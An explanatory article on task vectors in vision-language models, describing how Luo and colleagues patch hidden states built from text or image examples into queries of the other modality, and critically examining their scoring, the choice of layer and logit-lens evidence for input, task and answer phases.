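# Task vectors in vision-language models: how text and image specifications lead to a shared task representation

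## Background: vision-language models, in-context learning and task vectors

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and generates text. It can caption a photograph, answer a question about it or name the colour of the food in it. The user specifies the task in the prompt with an instruction, a few worked examples in words, or a few examples that pair an image with a word. Each of these is a task specification. While the network computes its answer, it holds long lists of numbers. For many simple tasks, one of these lists is enough to make the network perform the task in another prompt that doesn't specify it. Researchers call such a list a task vector. In 2023, two groups described task vectors, or something closely related, in text-only language models. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025) then reported in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task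 Representations* that VLMs also form task vectors, and that different specifications of the same task lead to similar vectors.

### How an image and a text become one sequence

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table gives each token an embedding, a vector of fixed length (4,096 numbers in Meta's LLaMA 7B). An image has no entry in that table, so a VLM needs another way to turn it into vectors of the same length.

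In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) chose a simple connection between the vision encoder and the language model for LLaVA, their openly released VLM. The vision encoder, taken from an existing image model called CLIP, cuts the image into small square patches and outputs a feature vector for each patch. A trained matrix W converts these feature vectors Z into visual tokens H = W·Z, which have the same length as word embeddings. The visual tokens go into the sequence before or after the words of the question, and the language model handles them like any other tokens.

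The connector sits between the encoder and the language model. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026) describes two dominant designs, projection connectors, which keep every patch, and resamplers, which compress the image into fewer tokens. LLaVA-1.5, the successor of LLaVA, uses a projection connector with a two-layer perceptron in place of LLaVA's single matrix (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). The VLM Idefics2 uses a resampler that cuts each image from 729 visual tokens to 64 (*What matters when building vision-language models?*, 2024), so five image examples take up 320 tokens of the prompt instead of 3,645. Averaging can also reduce the number of tokens. Google's Gemma 3 turns an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a 64 × 64 grid of patches, then pools the grid to 16 × 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens instead of 4,096 (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language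 Models*, 2026).

LLaVA and Idefics2 are late-fusion models, which combine a vision encoder with a language model already trained on text alone. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. First they froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projection W, on about 595,000 image-caption pairs, so that the projected image features fitted the language model's existing word embeddings. Then they trained W and the language model together on 158,000 samples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about images. In both stages, they trained the model to predict the next token of the correct answer.

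In early fusion, one transformer (the network type behind all the models here) learns from text and images from the start. One example is Adept's Fuyu-8B, which has no image encoder. A linear projection carries raw image patches straight into the first layer, as Adept describes in *Fuyu-8B*. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models to compare early and late fusion. The two performed about equally for the same computing budget, with early fusion slightly better at small sizes. But the late-fusion models were also trained from scratch, so the comparison is weak evidence about models like LLaVA, which start from an already trained language model. That starting point is the important difference for the study of task vectors, because a late-fusion VLM may have acquired its task vectors during earlier text-only training, which an early-fusion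 VLM never had.

### Hidden states, attention heads and causal masking

A transformer passes the sequence through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA 7B. After each layer it holds one vector for every token, the hidden state of that token at that layer. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the step from one layer to the next as

h(l) = h(l−1) + m(l) + a(l,1) + … + a(l,J)

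Here h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, m(l) is the output of a small network that works on each token separately, and a(l,1) to a(l,J) are the outputs of the layer's J attention heads. Attention heads are the components that move information from one position to another. Each head weighs the tokens in the sequence and adds a mixture of information from the heavily weighted ones to the current token. Since every layer adds to the hidden state, a researcher can isolate what one head contributed or insert a vector of their own. After the last layer, an output layer turns the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model generates its next token from those probabilities.

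Most of these models apply causal masking, so an attention head at a given token can draw only on that token and earlier ones. An example near the start of a prompt is therefore processed without any influence from the question at the end, while the last token before the answer can draw on the whole prompt. Researchers look for the task at this last token, called the delimiter, which is often a colon or an arrow. Image tokens are not always masked causally. Fuyu masks them like text, according to Adept's *Fuyu-8B Model Card*, but Shukor and colleagues let the tokens of an image attend to one another in both directions. In both cases, the delimiter comes after the images and can draw on them.

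### In-context learning

Given the prompt "France : Paris, Japan : Tokyo, Greece :", a capable language model continues with "Athens". It infers the task from the two pairs, without the word "capital" in the prompt or any change to its weights. This is in-context learning (ICL). The pairs are the examples, and "Greece" is the query, the new item to which the task applies. A few-shot prompt contains both examples and a query. A zero-shot prompt contains only the query, and the answer to "Greece :" alone could just as well be a currency or a continent. In a VLM, an image can replace the country's name in the examples, the query or both.

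A network could do this in at least two ways. It could compare the query with each example as it answers and copy the pattern of the closest match, without ever forming a summary of the task. Or it could first reduce the examples to a rule and then apply that rule to any query that follows.

### Task vectors and function vectors in text-only models

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, argued for the rule. Write S for the examples, x for the query and T for the model. Their claim is that

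T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

where A is a step that compresses the examples into one vector, θ = A(S), and f is a step that applies θ to the query without looking at the examples again. An ordinary run of the model does not keep these steps apart. The early layers can let the query leak into θ, and the later layers can go back to the examples. So Hendel and colleagues separated the steps by force:

1. They ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum", and an arrow as the delimiter token.
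2. They saved the hidden state of the arrow after some layer L. Since the real query was absent, this vector could not depend on it.
3. They ran the model again on the real query and an arrow, with no examples, and at layer L they overwrote the arrow's hidden state with the saved one.
4. They tried different values of L on a development set and kept the best, which lay at a similar intermediate depth in all the models.

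Patching replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with a hidden state from another. Suppose the first run's prompt pairs countries with capitals, and the second run's contains only "Greece" and an arrow. If patching a hidden state from the first run into the second makes the model answer "Athens", the task must have come from the patched vector, because nothing else in the second run specifies one.

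Across 18 tasks and seven models, the procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary ICL, while the same query without examples or patching reached only 10–20%. For countries and capitals in LLaMA 13B, accuracy was 0.86 with the examples in the prompt, 0.84 with the patched vector and 0.17 with neither. Under the standard in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), a task vector has formed when it beats the zero-shot prompt and comes close to ordinary ICL, as it does for LLaMA 13B on capitals. Some individual results were much worse than the averages. In the small model Pythia 2.8B, the vector for translating English into Spanish gave an accuracy of 0.26, against 0.76 for ordinary ICL, so it captured only part of what the model does with examples.

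Hendel and colleagues also tested task vectors on prompts with conflicting examples. They gave a model examples of turning verbs into the past tense and patched in the vector for turning them into "-ing" forms. The model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. On two other pairs of conflicting tasks, it performed the patched task in 77% and 78% of cases, so the vector mostly overrides the examples. These results cover only easy tasks with one-token answers, and Hendel and colleagues leave open how the model builds the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the examples, but still describes the mechanism as poorly understood.

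Todd and colleagues, working at the same time, asked which parts of the network carry the task to the last token. They built what they call a function vector from attention heads:

1. For each task they ran the model on many ICL prompts and averaged the output of every head at the last token.
2. They ran it on spoiled prompts, in which they had shuffled the answers among the examples so that no pattern remained.
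3. In those spoiled runs they replaced the output of one head at a time with its average from the intact prompts, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer rose.
4. They averaged this effect over all tasks and kept the strongest heads. In GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers of 16 heads each, they kept 10 of the 448.
5. They summed the average outputs of the selected heads for a task. The sum is the function vector, and they added it to the hidden state of the last token about a third of the way up the network.

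With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 5.5% of queries correctly on average over six tasks, and adding the function vector raised this to 57.5%. Todd and colleagues counted only queries that GPT-J answers correctly when it has ten examples, so the 57.5% measures how much of an existing ability the vector recovers, not accuracy on the whole task. The selected heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples ("Paris", "Tokyo"), which fits the idea that they move information about the task from those answers to the end of the prompt.

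When Todd and colleagues averaged whole hidden states instead of selected heads, GPT-J reached only 9.5%. This result can't be used to rank their method against the simpler vectors of Hendel and colleagues, because the two experiments differ in too many ways. Hendel and colleagues replaced the hidden state and searched for the best layer, whereas Todd and colleagues averaged over prompts, added the result to the existing hidden state, and fixed the layer in advance. Researchers later used both kinds of vector in VLMs. Luo and colleagues patch a whole hidden state at the delimiter, and others have built their vectors from attention heads.

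Something similar can arise from images alone. In *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied MAE-VQGAN, a vision-only model that receives a grid containing an example image, its transformed version and a new image, and fills in the missing fourth image. They averaged attention-head outputs for each task, used a search algorithm to choose where to insert the averages, and then removed the example from the grid. When the task was to separate an object from its background, the overlap between the predicted and true regions was 0.353 with the inserted vectors, compared with 0.338 for the original model with its example. That gain is smaller than the spread between test splits, but when the task was to brighten dark images, the error fell clearly, from 0.685 to 0.458. Inserting vectors only in the encoder mostly failed, inserting them only in the decoder worked better,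 and the best results generally required both. The model does not process its input from left to right, so it has no final token where a summary of the task would naturally collect.

### Reading and comparing vectors

Patching can show that a vector induces a task, but not what the vector contains. To examine its contents, researchers often use the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The output layer normally receives only the last layer's hidden state. The logit lens feeds it a hidden state from an earlier layer and lists the most probable vocabulary tokens. Hendel and colleagues applied it to the country-to-capital vector of LLaMA 13B. The top ten tokens included "Paris" and "Madrid", along with "capital" and "cities", which had never appeared in the prompt.

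Such lists need some caution. In Pythia 12B, the vector for the same task decoded to "the", "in", "a" and a string of single letters, although patching raised accuracy in that model too. The top decoded tokens also do not capture whatever induces the task. Todd and colleagues constructed a vector whose decoding matched the top 100 tokens of their antonym vector. It produced correct antonyms in 4.8% of zero-shot prompts, compared with 48.2% for the original.

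To compare two vectors with each other, researchers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity depends only on the vectors' directions, not their lengths. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way and score 1; (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles and score 0; (1, 0) and (1, 1) score about 0.71. In a real network, hidden states from unrelated prompts rarely have a similarity near 0, because they share much that is unrelated to the task. Luo and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.58 between mismatched task vectors. In that setting, a similarity of 0.6 would not be evidence of a shared task, so any reported value needs to be compared with a baseline of this kind.

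### The other meaning of "task vector"

The name is older than the hidden states that now bear it. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, coined it for a difference between weights. They fine-tuned a model on a task, which means they continued its training on data for that task, and subtracted the old weights from the new ones:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(pretrained)

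Adding a scaled copy of τ to the pretrained weights makes the model better at the task, and subtracting it makes the model worse. Ilharco and colleagues used subtraction to make the language model GPT-2 Large less toxic. They fine-tuned it on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original weights, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

Such a vector has as many entries as the model has weights, billions in a large model, and obtaining it requires a round of training. It also changes the model for every later prompt. The task vector of Hendel and colleagues is one hidden state, 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B. The model computes it in a single run, without any change to its weights, and it affects only the run that receives it. Hendel and colleagues knowingly gave the term a second meaning because the motivation was similar. Work on task vectors in VLMs,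 including that of Luo and colleagues, follows their usage.

### Words and pictures

In a text-only model, every example enters through the same embedding table, so it is not very surprising that different sets of examples for one task produce similar vectors. In a VLM, the word "Greece" enters through that table, but an image representing Greece enters through an encoder and a connector, or through a projection of raw patches. There is some reason to expect both routes to lead to the same task representation, because the same upper layers have to produce "Athens" in either case, and one representation per task takes less capacity than a separate one for each way of specifying it. But training does not require this, as Luo and colleagues point out about VLMs in general. In LLaVA, for example, the captioning stage pulls image features towards word embeddings, and the rest of training rewards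 only correct answers. This raises the question of whether a task shown in pictures and the same task written in words yield the same vector, since training aligns the image and text embeddings but not the task summaries that the model builds from them.

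## How a task vector is extracted from one modality and patched into another

To test whether text and images lead to the same task vector, a researcher can compute the vector from written examples and patch it into the model's run on an image. If the model then performs the task on the image, the vector works outside the modality it came from. Luo and colleagues call this cross-modal patching. It follows the procedure of Hendel and colleagues, but with the examples in one modality and the query in the other.

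### The two runs

Transfer from text to images takes two runs of the same VLM, one on the examples and one on the query:

1. Write five text examples in a fixed template. Each example has "Q:" and the input on one line, then "A:" and the answer on the next.
2. Run the model on this prompt and save the hidden state of the last delimiter token after layer l. This token is the colon after "A" in the fifth example.
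3. Run the model on the image query alone. The query has the same template, with the image after "Q:" and nothing after "A:".
4. When this second run reaches layer l, overwrite the hidden state of the colon after "A" with the saved one.
5. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read the first token that the model generates.

In formulas, the two runs are

h(t, l, txt) = f(p(t, txt))

y(img) = f_patch(x(img) | h(t, l, txt))

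In the first line, t is the task, p(t, txt) is the prompt with text examples of that task, f is the VLM, and h(t, l, txt) is the task vector, which is the hidden state of the delimiter token after layer l. In the second line, x(img) is the image query, f_patch is the same VLM with the delimiter token's hidden state after layer l replaced by the task vector, and y(img) is its answer. The vertical bar means "given". Exchanging txt and img gives the formula for transfer from image examples to text queries.

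The saved state goes to the token with the same role, usually at a different position in the sequence because an image takes up many tokens. For LLaVA-1.5, Luo and colleagues' released code shifts the position of the colon by 575, since one image placeholder becomes 576 visual tokens.

*Task Vectors are Cross-Modal* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024), the first version of their 2025 paper, gives an example in which Idefics2 has to name France's capital from an image of the French flag. The five text examples pair Peru with Lima, Australia with Canberra, Micronesia with Palikir, Cameroon with Yaoundé and South Korea with Seoul. When the model receives only the flag, it answers "France". When the prompt also includes the five pairs, it still answers "France", then continues with the template and "Italy". When it receives the flag with the task vector from the text pairs patched in, it answers "Paris".

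In the first run, the hidden state at the colon after "A" in the South Korea example can contain information from the four complete pairs and from "South Korea", but not from "Seoul", which comes later. The model has to predict a capital at this token, so the hidden state here is a natural place to look for the task. In the second run, the colon comes after the flag. Its hidden state may have gathered some information about the image by layer l, and the patch overwrites that information. But the patch doesn't change the hidden states of the image tokens, so the attention heads in later layers can still bring in information about the flag. France is not among the five pairs, so "Paris" has to come from the image and the model's knowledge of France, while the patched vector supplies the task.

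Some researchers add a vector to the hidden states instead of overwriting one of them. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) describes a method that derives a vector from pairs of almost identical inputs in one modality and adds it to the tokens of the other at several layers. Adding keeps what the model had already computed, but unlike overwriting, it requires choosing a strength for the vector, and the usable strengths differ greatly between text and image generation.

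A text vector can transfer successfully without being nearly identical to the image vector. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that in the VLM Qwen3-VL, adding a text-derived emotion vector at the image tokens raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 6.07 on one set of face photographs, compared with 5.34 for the image-derived vector. The two vectors had similar effects despite their low cosine similarity. They represent emotions, not tasks, and the method adds them instead of patching them in, so the result does not carry over directly to Luo and colleagues' work. But it is a reason to measure transfer and similarity separately.

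### What else the vector may carry

As in text-only models, the task vector can also contain information about the last input, which is "South Korea" in the example. A hidden state from one of the last layers may already encode the answer, "Seoul", and patching it in would make the model answer "Seoul" for any flag.

Hendel and colleagues faced the same problem with their dummy query. Blocking the model's attention to the query while it formed the vector performed poorly, so they kept the dummy query and tested its effect. In LLaMA 7B, they made 50 vectors per task, each from different examples and a different dummy query. Vectors for the same task were closer to one another than to vectors for other tasks, so the choice of examples and dummy query affects the vector less than the task does.

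Luo and colleagues use the input of the fifth example in place of a dummy query. To reduce that input's influence, they average the task vector over different sets of examples, as the 2024 version of the paper describes. The formula in the 2025 version omits the mean, but their released code still computes it. For each task, the code builds 30 prompts of five examples from the validation items, saves the delimiter's hidden state in each, and averages the 30 vectors. It then patches the same average into every test query.

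Averaging dilutes "South Korea" among the other countries, but it can't remove what all the prompts share, such as the fact that every answer in the capital task is a city. A vector that encoded only "answer with a city" might also turn the French flag into "Paris", because Paris is the city people most often mention with France. The design does not fully distinguish such a vector from one that encodes the relation between a country and its capital. But the antonym vector that Todd and colleagues rebuilt from decoded tokens performed poorly, which makes it less likely that task vectors encode only the answer category.

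Averaging also makes the comparison with prompting uneven. A few-shot prompt contains five examples, while the patched vector draws on 30 prompts and up to 30 different examples. Although the vector is a single list of numbers, as Luo and colleagues emphasise, it can summarise more evidence about the task than the few-shot prompt contains. They used vectors from a single five-example prompt only in a separate comparison with instructions.

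The two runs also share a template. The query still contains "Q:" and "A:", which signal that a short answer should follow, and the vector goes into the same kind of slot it came from. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with Idefics2's own chat format, and patching still outperformed prompting by a wide margin. But they changed the template in both runs, so they didn't test whether patching works when the templates differ.

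Todd and colleagues tested mismatched templates in GPT-J, a text-only model. When they added function vectors to zero-shot prompts in 20 other templates, accuracy averaged 40.0%, with large variation, compared with 57.5% in the original template and 6.2% without the vector. They also inserted words into ordinary sentences such as "When I think of x, I usually". With the antonym vector, GPT-J produced the correct antonym within five tokens in 46% to 68% of cases, depending on the sentence, and in less than 3% without it. In text-only models, then, the vectors still work when the template changes, but less well. The evidence for image queries is only partial. Vectors extracted from instructions written as bare sentences, without a template, still work, but the image query keeps its "Q:" and "A:".

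### The six tasks

Luo and colleagues designed six tasks that they could express equally well in words, in images and as an instruction. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer among the examples, without looking at the query.

| Task | Text example | Image in the image version | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country-Capital | Greece : Athens | Flag | 0.00 |
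| Country-Currency | Italy : Euro | Flag | 0.12 |
| Animal-Latin | Gray Wolf : Canis lupus | Animal | 0.00 |
| Animal-Young | Common Dolphin : calf | Animal | 0.18 |
| Food-Color | Persimmon : orange | Fruit or vegetable | 0.24 |
| Food-Flavor | Strawberry : sweet | Fruit or vegetable | 0.31 |

The country-capital and currency pairs come from Todd and colleagues. Luo and colleagues made the currency task harder by removing the country from each currency's name, because only the first token counts and a model could otherwise get "Australian dollar" right by starting with "Australian". The Latin names come from the mammals in iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs. The food colour task is based on an example that Hendel and colleagues used to illustrate in-context learning, where an apple is red and a lime is green. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated some of the other labels,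 and Luo and colleagues checked them by hand.

The images come from Wikipedia, because Luo and colleagues found that they show more typical and recognisable examples than the usual computer vision datasets. This makes the task easier to isolate, but it means the results apply to clear pictures. In the flavour task, the label is a matter of judgement, but an answer of "tart" for a strawberry still counts as wrong if the label is "sweet".

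Each task has 30 validation items and 100 test items, with the same split for text and images. The researchers draw the examples at random and exclude the query. The patched vector comes from validation items and the queries come from test items, so the vector can't contain the answer to a test query from having that query as one of its examples.

The tasks come in pairs that share the same kind of query. For a flag, the correct answer is the country's capital in one task and its currency in the other. For a picture of an animal, it is the Latin name or the word for the animal's young. The pairs serve as a control, because if patching only disturbed the model and stopped it from naming the picture, the French flag would not produce "Paris" with one vector and "euro" with another.

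### The three models

Luo and colleagues ran the procedure on three open models of similar size. LLaVA-1.5 is a late-fusion model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, built from the CLIP vision encoder and the language model Vicuna. It can't learn from image examples in the prompt, so it was tested only on transfer from text to images. Idefics2 is also a late-fusion model, with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, built from the SigLIP vision encoder and the language model Mistral. Its developers trained it on documents that mix images and text, which prepares it to learn from image examples. It performed best of the three, and all the paper's worked examples use it.

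Mantis-Fuyu is Fuyu-8B with further instruction training. It has 36 layers and accepts image examples. Because it is the only early-fusion model in the experiment, the claim that shared task vectors do not require a pretrained language model depends heavily on it. One model is weak evidence about early fusion in general, particularly since this one performs poorly on several of the tasks even with image examples.

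By default, the released code loads the models with their weights rounded to 4 bits, which saves memory but may reduce accuracy. Prompting and patching both use the rounded weights, so the rounding should affect the absolute accuracy of each method more than the comparison between them.

### Baselines, scoring and the choice of layer

Accuracy after patching needs a baseline for comparison. The lowest baseline is the image query alone, with no examples and no patch. In this condition, the models mostly name what is in the picture, such as "France", and average accuracy is 0.00 for LLaVA-1.5 and Mantis-Fuyu and 0.01 for Idefics2.

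For some tasks, always giving the most common answer among the examples is a baseline that is harder to beat. A vector might push the model towards "green" without conveying the idea of a colour and still be right for many vegetables. On food flavour, a patched vector has to score above 0.31 to provide any evidence that the model applied the task to the particular fruit. Capitals and Latin names give the clearest evidence because their answers hardly repeat, which makes the baseline 0.00.

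Luo and colleagues care most about the comparison with few-shot prompting. In few-shot prompting, the model has all five text examples in its prompt when it answers the image query, but patching gave higher average accuracy in all three models. The 2024 version suggests that text examples followed by an image query may be an unusual input for these models, although either part alone is not. If so, patching does better partly because it avoids this combination. Luo and colleagues therefore also tested image examples with image queries, which don't require the model to switch modality, both in one prompt and through patching.

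According to the paper, an answer counts as correct if the first generated token exactly matches the label. The released code is more lenient. It generates one token and accepts it if the label begins with that token or the token begins with the label. Long names need a rule like this because models split them into several tokens. "Can" would count for "Canis lupus", and "San" would count for both San José and San Salvador. The score therefore does not show that the model would have finished the name correctly. In other cases the rule is too strict, since it rejects "A joey" when the label is "joey" and rejects correct synonyms.

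Accuracy also depends on more than the task vector. To name Micronesia's currency from its flag, the model has to recognise the flag, know the currency and apply the right task, and a failure at any step counts as an error. Unlike Todd and colleagues, Luo and colleagues also score queries that the model can't answer even with examples in the prompt, so low accuracy on a task is weak evidence that the vector failed to convey it. Small differences on a single task may also be noise. Luo and colleagues average over three random seeds, but with 100 test items an accuracy near 0.5 still has a standard error of about 0.05.

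The formula does not fix the layer l. Luo and colleagues try every layer on the validation items and keep the one with the highest average accuracy over the six tasks, so each model has one layer for all tasks. In the released code it is layer 15 for LLaVA-1.5, 16 for Idefics2 and 23 for Mantis-Fuyu, counting from zero. Using a single layer probably lowers accuracy somewhat on tasks that peak at other layers, but it reduces the risk of choosing a layer that suits a task only by chance. The validation step has a small flaw, because the code patches the averaged vector into queries that were also used as examples to compute it. This could affect which layer is chosen, but the final accuracies come from separate test items.

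### The cost of prompting and patching

Patching also removes the examples from the second run, and Luo and colleagues measured how much computation this saves. They used 30 text examples with long image descriptions, where the saving should be large, and averaged over 100 runs.

| Method | Time per run | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Examples and query in one prompt | 2.20 s | 20.02 GB |
| Patched task vector and query | 0.20 s | 8.21 GB |
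| Query alone | 0.19 s | 8.21 GB |

Patching was 11 times faster than prompting and used less than half the memory. It added almost no computation to the query, since it only overwrites one hidden state. The low memory figure suggests that the measurement used compressed weights, because a model with 7 or 8 billion weights needs at least 14 GB at the usual 16 bits per weight.

These figures leave out the first run, which takes about as long as one few-shot prompt. If that is 2.2 seconds, a single query takes 2.4 seconds with patching and 2.2 with prompting, while 100 queries take about 22 seconds and 220 seconds. Averaging over 30 prompts multiplies the initial time, and a search over 32 layers with 30 validation items adds 960 short runs per task. Prompting can also be faster than the table shows if the system processes the examples once and stores the intermediate results for later queries.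 This avoids most of the repeated computation, but the stored results take up memory. Patching therefore saves the most time when a user applies one long set of examples to many queries and the system does not store these results.

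## What the delimiter token holds at each layer: input, task, answer

Patching works best near the middle of LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2, and somewhat later in Mantis-Fuyu. To see what the delimiter token contains, Luo and colleagues ran Idefics2 on examples without patching and decoded the delimiter's hidden state after every layer. Through the layers, the hidden state first decodes to a token that stands for the colon, then to a word that describes the task, and finally to the answer. This happened at about the same depths with text and image examples.

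### From the colon to a city

For each task and modality, Luo and colleagues drew 100 sets of five examples and used the logit lens to decode the delimiter's hidden state after each of the 32 layers. To summarize the results, they counted how often each token was the most probable across the 100 sets.

In the early layers, the delimiter's hidden state in the capital task most often decodes to "auf", German for "on", which has nothing to do with capitals. Luo and colleagues explain that in Idefics2 this token corresponds to the colon in general. The model uses one table to turn tokens into embeddings and another to turn hidden states into predictions, so a hidden state that has changed little since the colon entered the network may not decode to a colon. The "input" of the input phase is therefore the colon itself, not the last country or the set of examples.

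In the middle layers, "headquarters" becomes the most common token. In the last layers, city names such as Rome replace it. The input phase covers roughly the first 50% of the layers, the task phase the next 40% and the answer phase the last 10%. In Idefics2, these phases span about 16, 13 and 3 layers. Luo and colleagues conclude that the hidden state first encodes only the colon, then compresses the examples into a summary of the task, and finally turns that summary into an answer.

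The abstract of the paper's first version, from 2024, presented the phases as a main finding about VLMs in general. The 2025 abstract leaves them out, although the analysis remains in the body. Luo and colleagues don't explain the change, but the later abstract fits the evidence better, since they decoded the layers of only one VLM.

### Which words appear in the task phase

To examine the task phase, Luo and colleagues averaged the hidden states from layer 18 over many runs and listed the five most probable tokens for each task and modality.

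| Task | In both lists | Only from text examples | Only from image examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country-Capital | headquarters, cities, city | cidade, centro | administr, (non-word) |
| Country-Currency | currency (twice), dollars | dollar, Currency | undefined, (non-word) |
| Animal-Latin | species, genus, mamm | habitat, american | spec, creature |
| Animal-Young | young | pup, babies, baby, called | species, scriptstyle, animal, teenager |
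| Food-Color | green, yellow | pink, purple, orange | yes (twice), verd |
| Food-Flavor | (no shared token) | flavor, taste, mild, flav, tastes | yes, none, anger, cerca, vegetables |

For each of the first three tasks, the top token is the same in both modalities: "headquarters", "currency" and "species". Luo and colleagues point out that the model could instead have placed the vectors from image examples near unused nonsense tokens. Instructions also often produce vectors that decode to words for the task.

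The other tasks fit less well. Food-Color decodes to colours, which are possible answers, and the word "color" is not among the top five in either modality. The list is an average over runs, so each run may have several colours near the top or only one. If each has only one, some runs would already have reached an answer at layer 18. For Food-Flavor, the text examples give "flavor" and "taste", but the image examples give "yes", "none" and "anger". "Yes" and "none" are common short answers to questions about pictures, so this vector may encode little more than the expectation of a short answer.

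Luo and colleagues note that the decodings from images are generally noisier and suggest that text examples could convey a cleaner version of the task. But a clean decoding doesn't guarantee a useful vector. When patched into image queries, the Animal-Young vector from images gives an accuracy of only 0.03, even though it decodes to "young", while the Food-Color vector from images decodes to "green" and "yes" and reaches 0.39. The patched vectors come from layer 16, two layers before the decoded ones, but that small gap is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

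The agreement between modalities could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the hidden state summarises only the answers. An image example consists of a picture and a written answer, so both versions of the capital task contain words like "Lima" and "Canberra", and a summary of these could decode to "city" in either case. The attention heads that Todd and colleagues selected in text-only models do attend mostly to the answers. The six tasks have different kinds of answers, so the decodings can't show whether the state summarises the answers or the task. A useful control would compare two tasks with the same answers but different relations, such as a country's capital and its largest city, using only countries where one city is both.

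### How the vectors group

Luo and colleagues also compared whole hidden states using t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions so that similar vectors are near each other. Closeness between neighbouring points is meaningful, but the size of a cluster and the distance between clusters mean little.

Two maps plot hidden states from layer 23, later in the task phase. One contains task vectors, each from a single set of examples. The other contains the hidden states of the inputs in those examples (the country names or flags), without the answers and the template. Each map has 360 points, 30 chosen at random for each combination of task and modality.

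On the map of inputs, the points group by modality, not by task. On the map of task vectors, the points group mostly by task, and each group mixes text and image examples. The model therefore seems to represent images and text separately at the input positions, while the delimiter's hidden state depends much less on modality.

Part of this contrast is built into the comparison, because a flag and a country name enter the network as very different vectors, whereas the delimiter is the same colon in both prompts and starts from the same embedding. In the 2024 version of the paper, Luo and colleagues report that text examples, image examples and instructions for the same task start in clearly separate clusters on the maps, then move together and finally mix. So the delimiter first picks up differences between the specifications and later loses most of them, which suggests that the match between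 task vectors across modalities isn't simply left over from the shared embedding. Shared written answers could still be responsible for some of the mixing.

The two food tasks overlap on the map of task vectors. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because colour and flavour are correlated, as in ripe fruit. The shared fruit and vegetable inputs can't be the only reason, because the two country tasks also share inputs, as do the two animal tasks, and both pairs are separate on the map. A vague representation of the food tasks could also contribute, since "yes" appears in the image decodings of both.

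### What the three curves measure

To find the boundaries between the phases, Luo and colleagues plotted a curve across the layers for each of the input, the task and the answer. Each curve follows a token they chose beforehand. The input token is always "auf", the task token is "capital", "currency", "species", "baby", "color" or "flavor", and the answer token is the correct label in each run. The three values add up to 100% at every layer.

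That total hides the rest of the vocabulary. The output layer first gives every token a score, called a logit. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum, which turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose that at some layer the logits are 2 for "auf", 6 for "capital" and 3 for the correct city. Among these three tokens, the share of "capital" is

e⁶ / (e² + e⁶ + e³) ≈ 403 / 431 ≈ 94%

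Now suppose that another token in the vocabulary has a logit of 12. The share of "capital" on the plot is still 94%, but its actual probability is at most

e⁶ / (e² + e⁶ + e³ + e¹²) ≈ 403 / 163,186 ≈ 0.25%

On the plot, this layer would appear to be firmly in the task phase, although the model's output layer gives almost all the probability to a token that isn't plotted.

The table of decodings suggests that something like this happens. At layer 18, "capital" is not among the top five tokens for the capital task in either modality. "Color" is also missing from both lists for its task, and "baby" and "flavor" appear only with text examples. In the capital task, the task curve shows that "capital" ranks above "auf" and the correct city, but the top token is "headquarters". The counts of top tokens are better evidence for the phases because they don't require choosing tokens in advance.

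The paper's text also describes Luo and colleagues applying the softmax to the three tokens' probabilities, but their pseudocode applies it to the logits. With logits, the result is each token's probability divided by the sum of the three. With probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, every share would fall between 1 / (e + 2), about 21%, and e / (e + 2), about 58%. In the example above, all three shares would be close to 33%. The curves could then hardly show a dominant phase, so the pseudocode is probably accurate.

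A plot of the actual probabilities avoids these problems. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) plotted them for Llama 2, a family of text-only models from Meta. They gave the models four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, and tracked the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent across the layers. In the first half of the layers, both were close to zero. The whole distribution was nearly flat, with an entropy of about 14 bits, equivalent to a choice among about 16,000 equally likely tokens. A three-way share calculated from such a flat distribution could still show a clear winner.

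### How far to trust the logit lens

The logit lens is least reliable in the early layers, where "auf" appears, because those layers may encode information in directions that the output layer isn't trained to decode. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens also systematically gives some tokens more probability than the final layer does. This bias lasts until the very end of the network. The long run of "auf" may therefore be partly an artifact of the method.

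The tuned lens corrects for these differences. At each layer, it decodes A·h + b instead of the hidden state h, where the matrix A and offset b are trained to bring the decoded probabilities as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, 2025) applied it to four text-only models and found that the early layers mostly decode to very common words. In the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens account for more than 75% of the top predictions, compared with about a third in the last layer. Gupta and colleagues interpret these early predictions as guesses that the model makes before it has gathered much context. The model replaces about 80% of them by the last layer.

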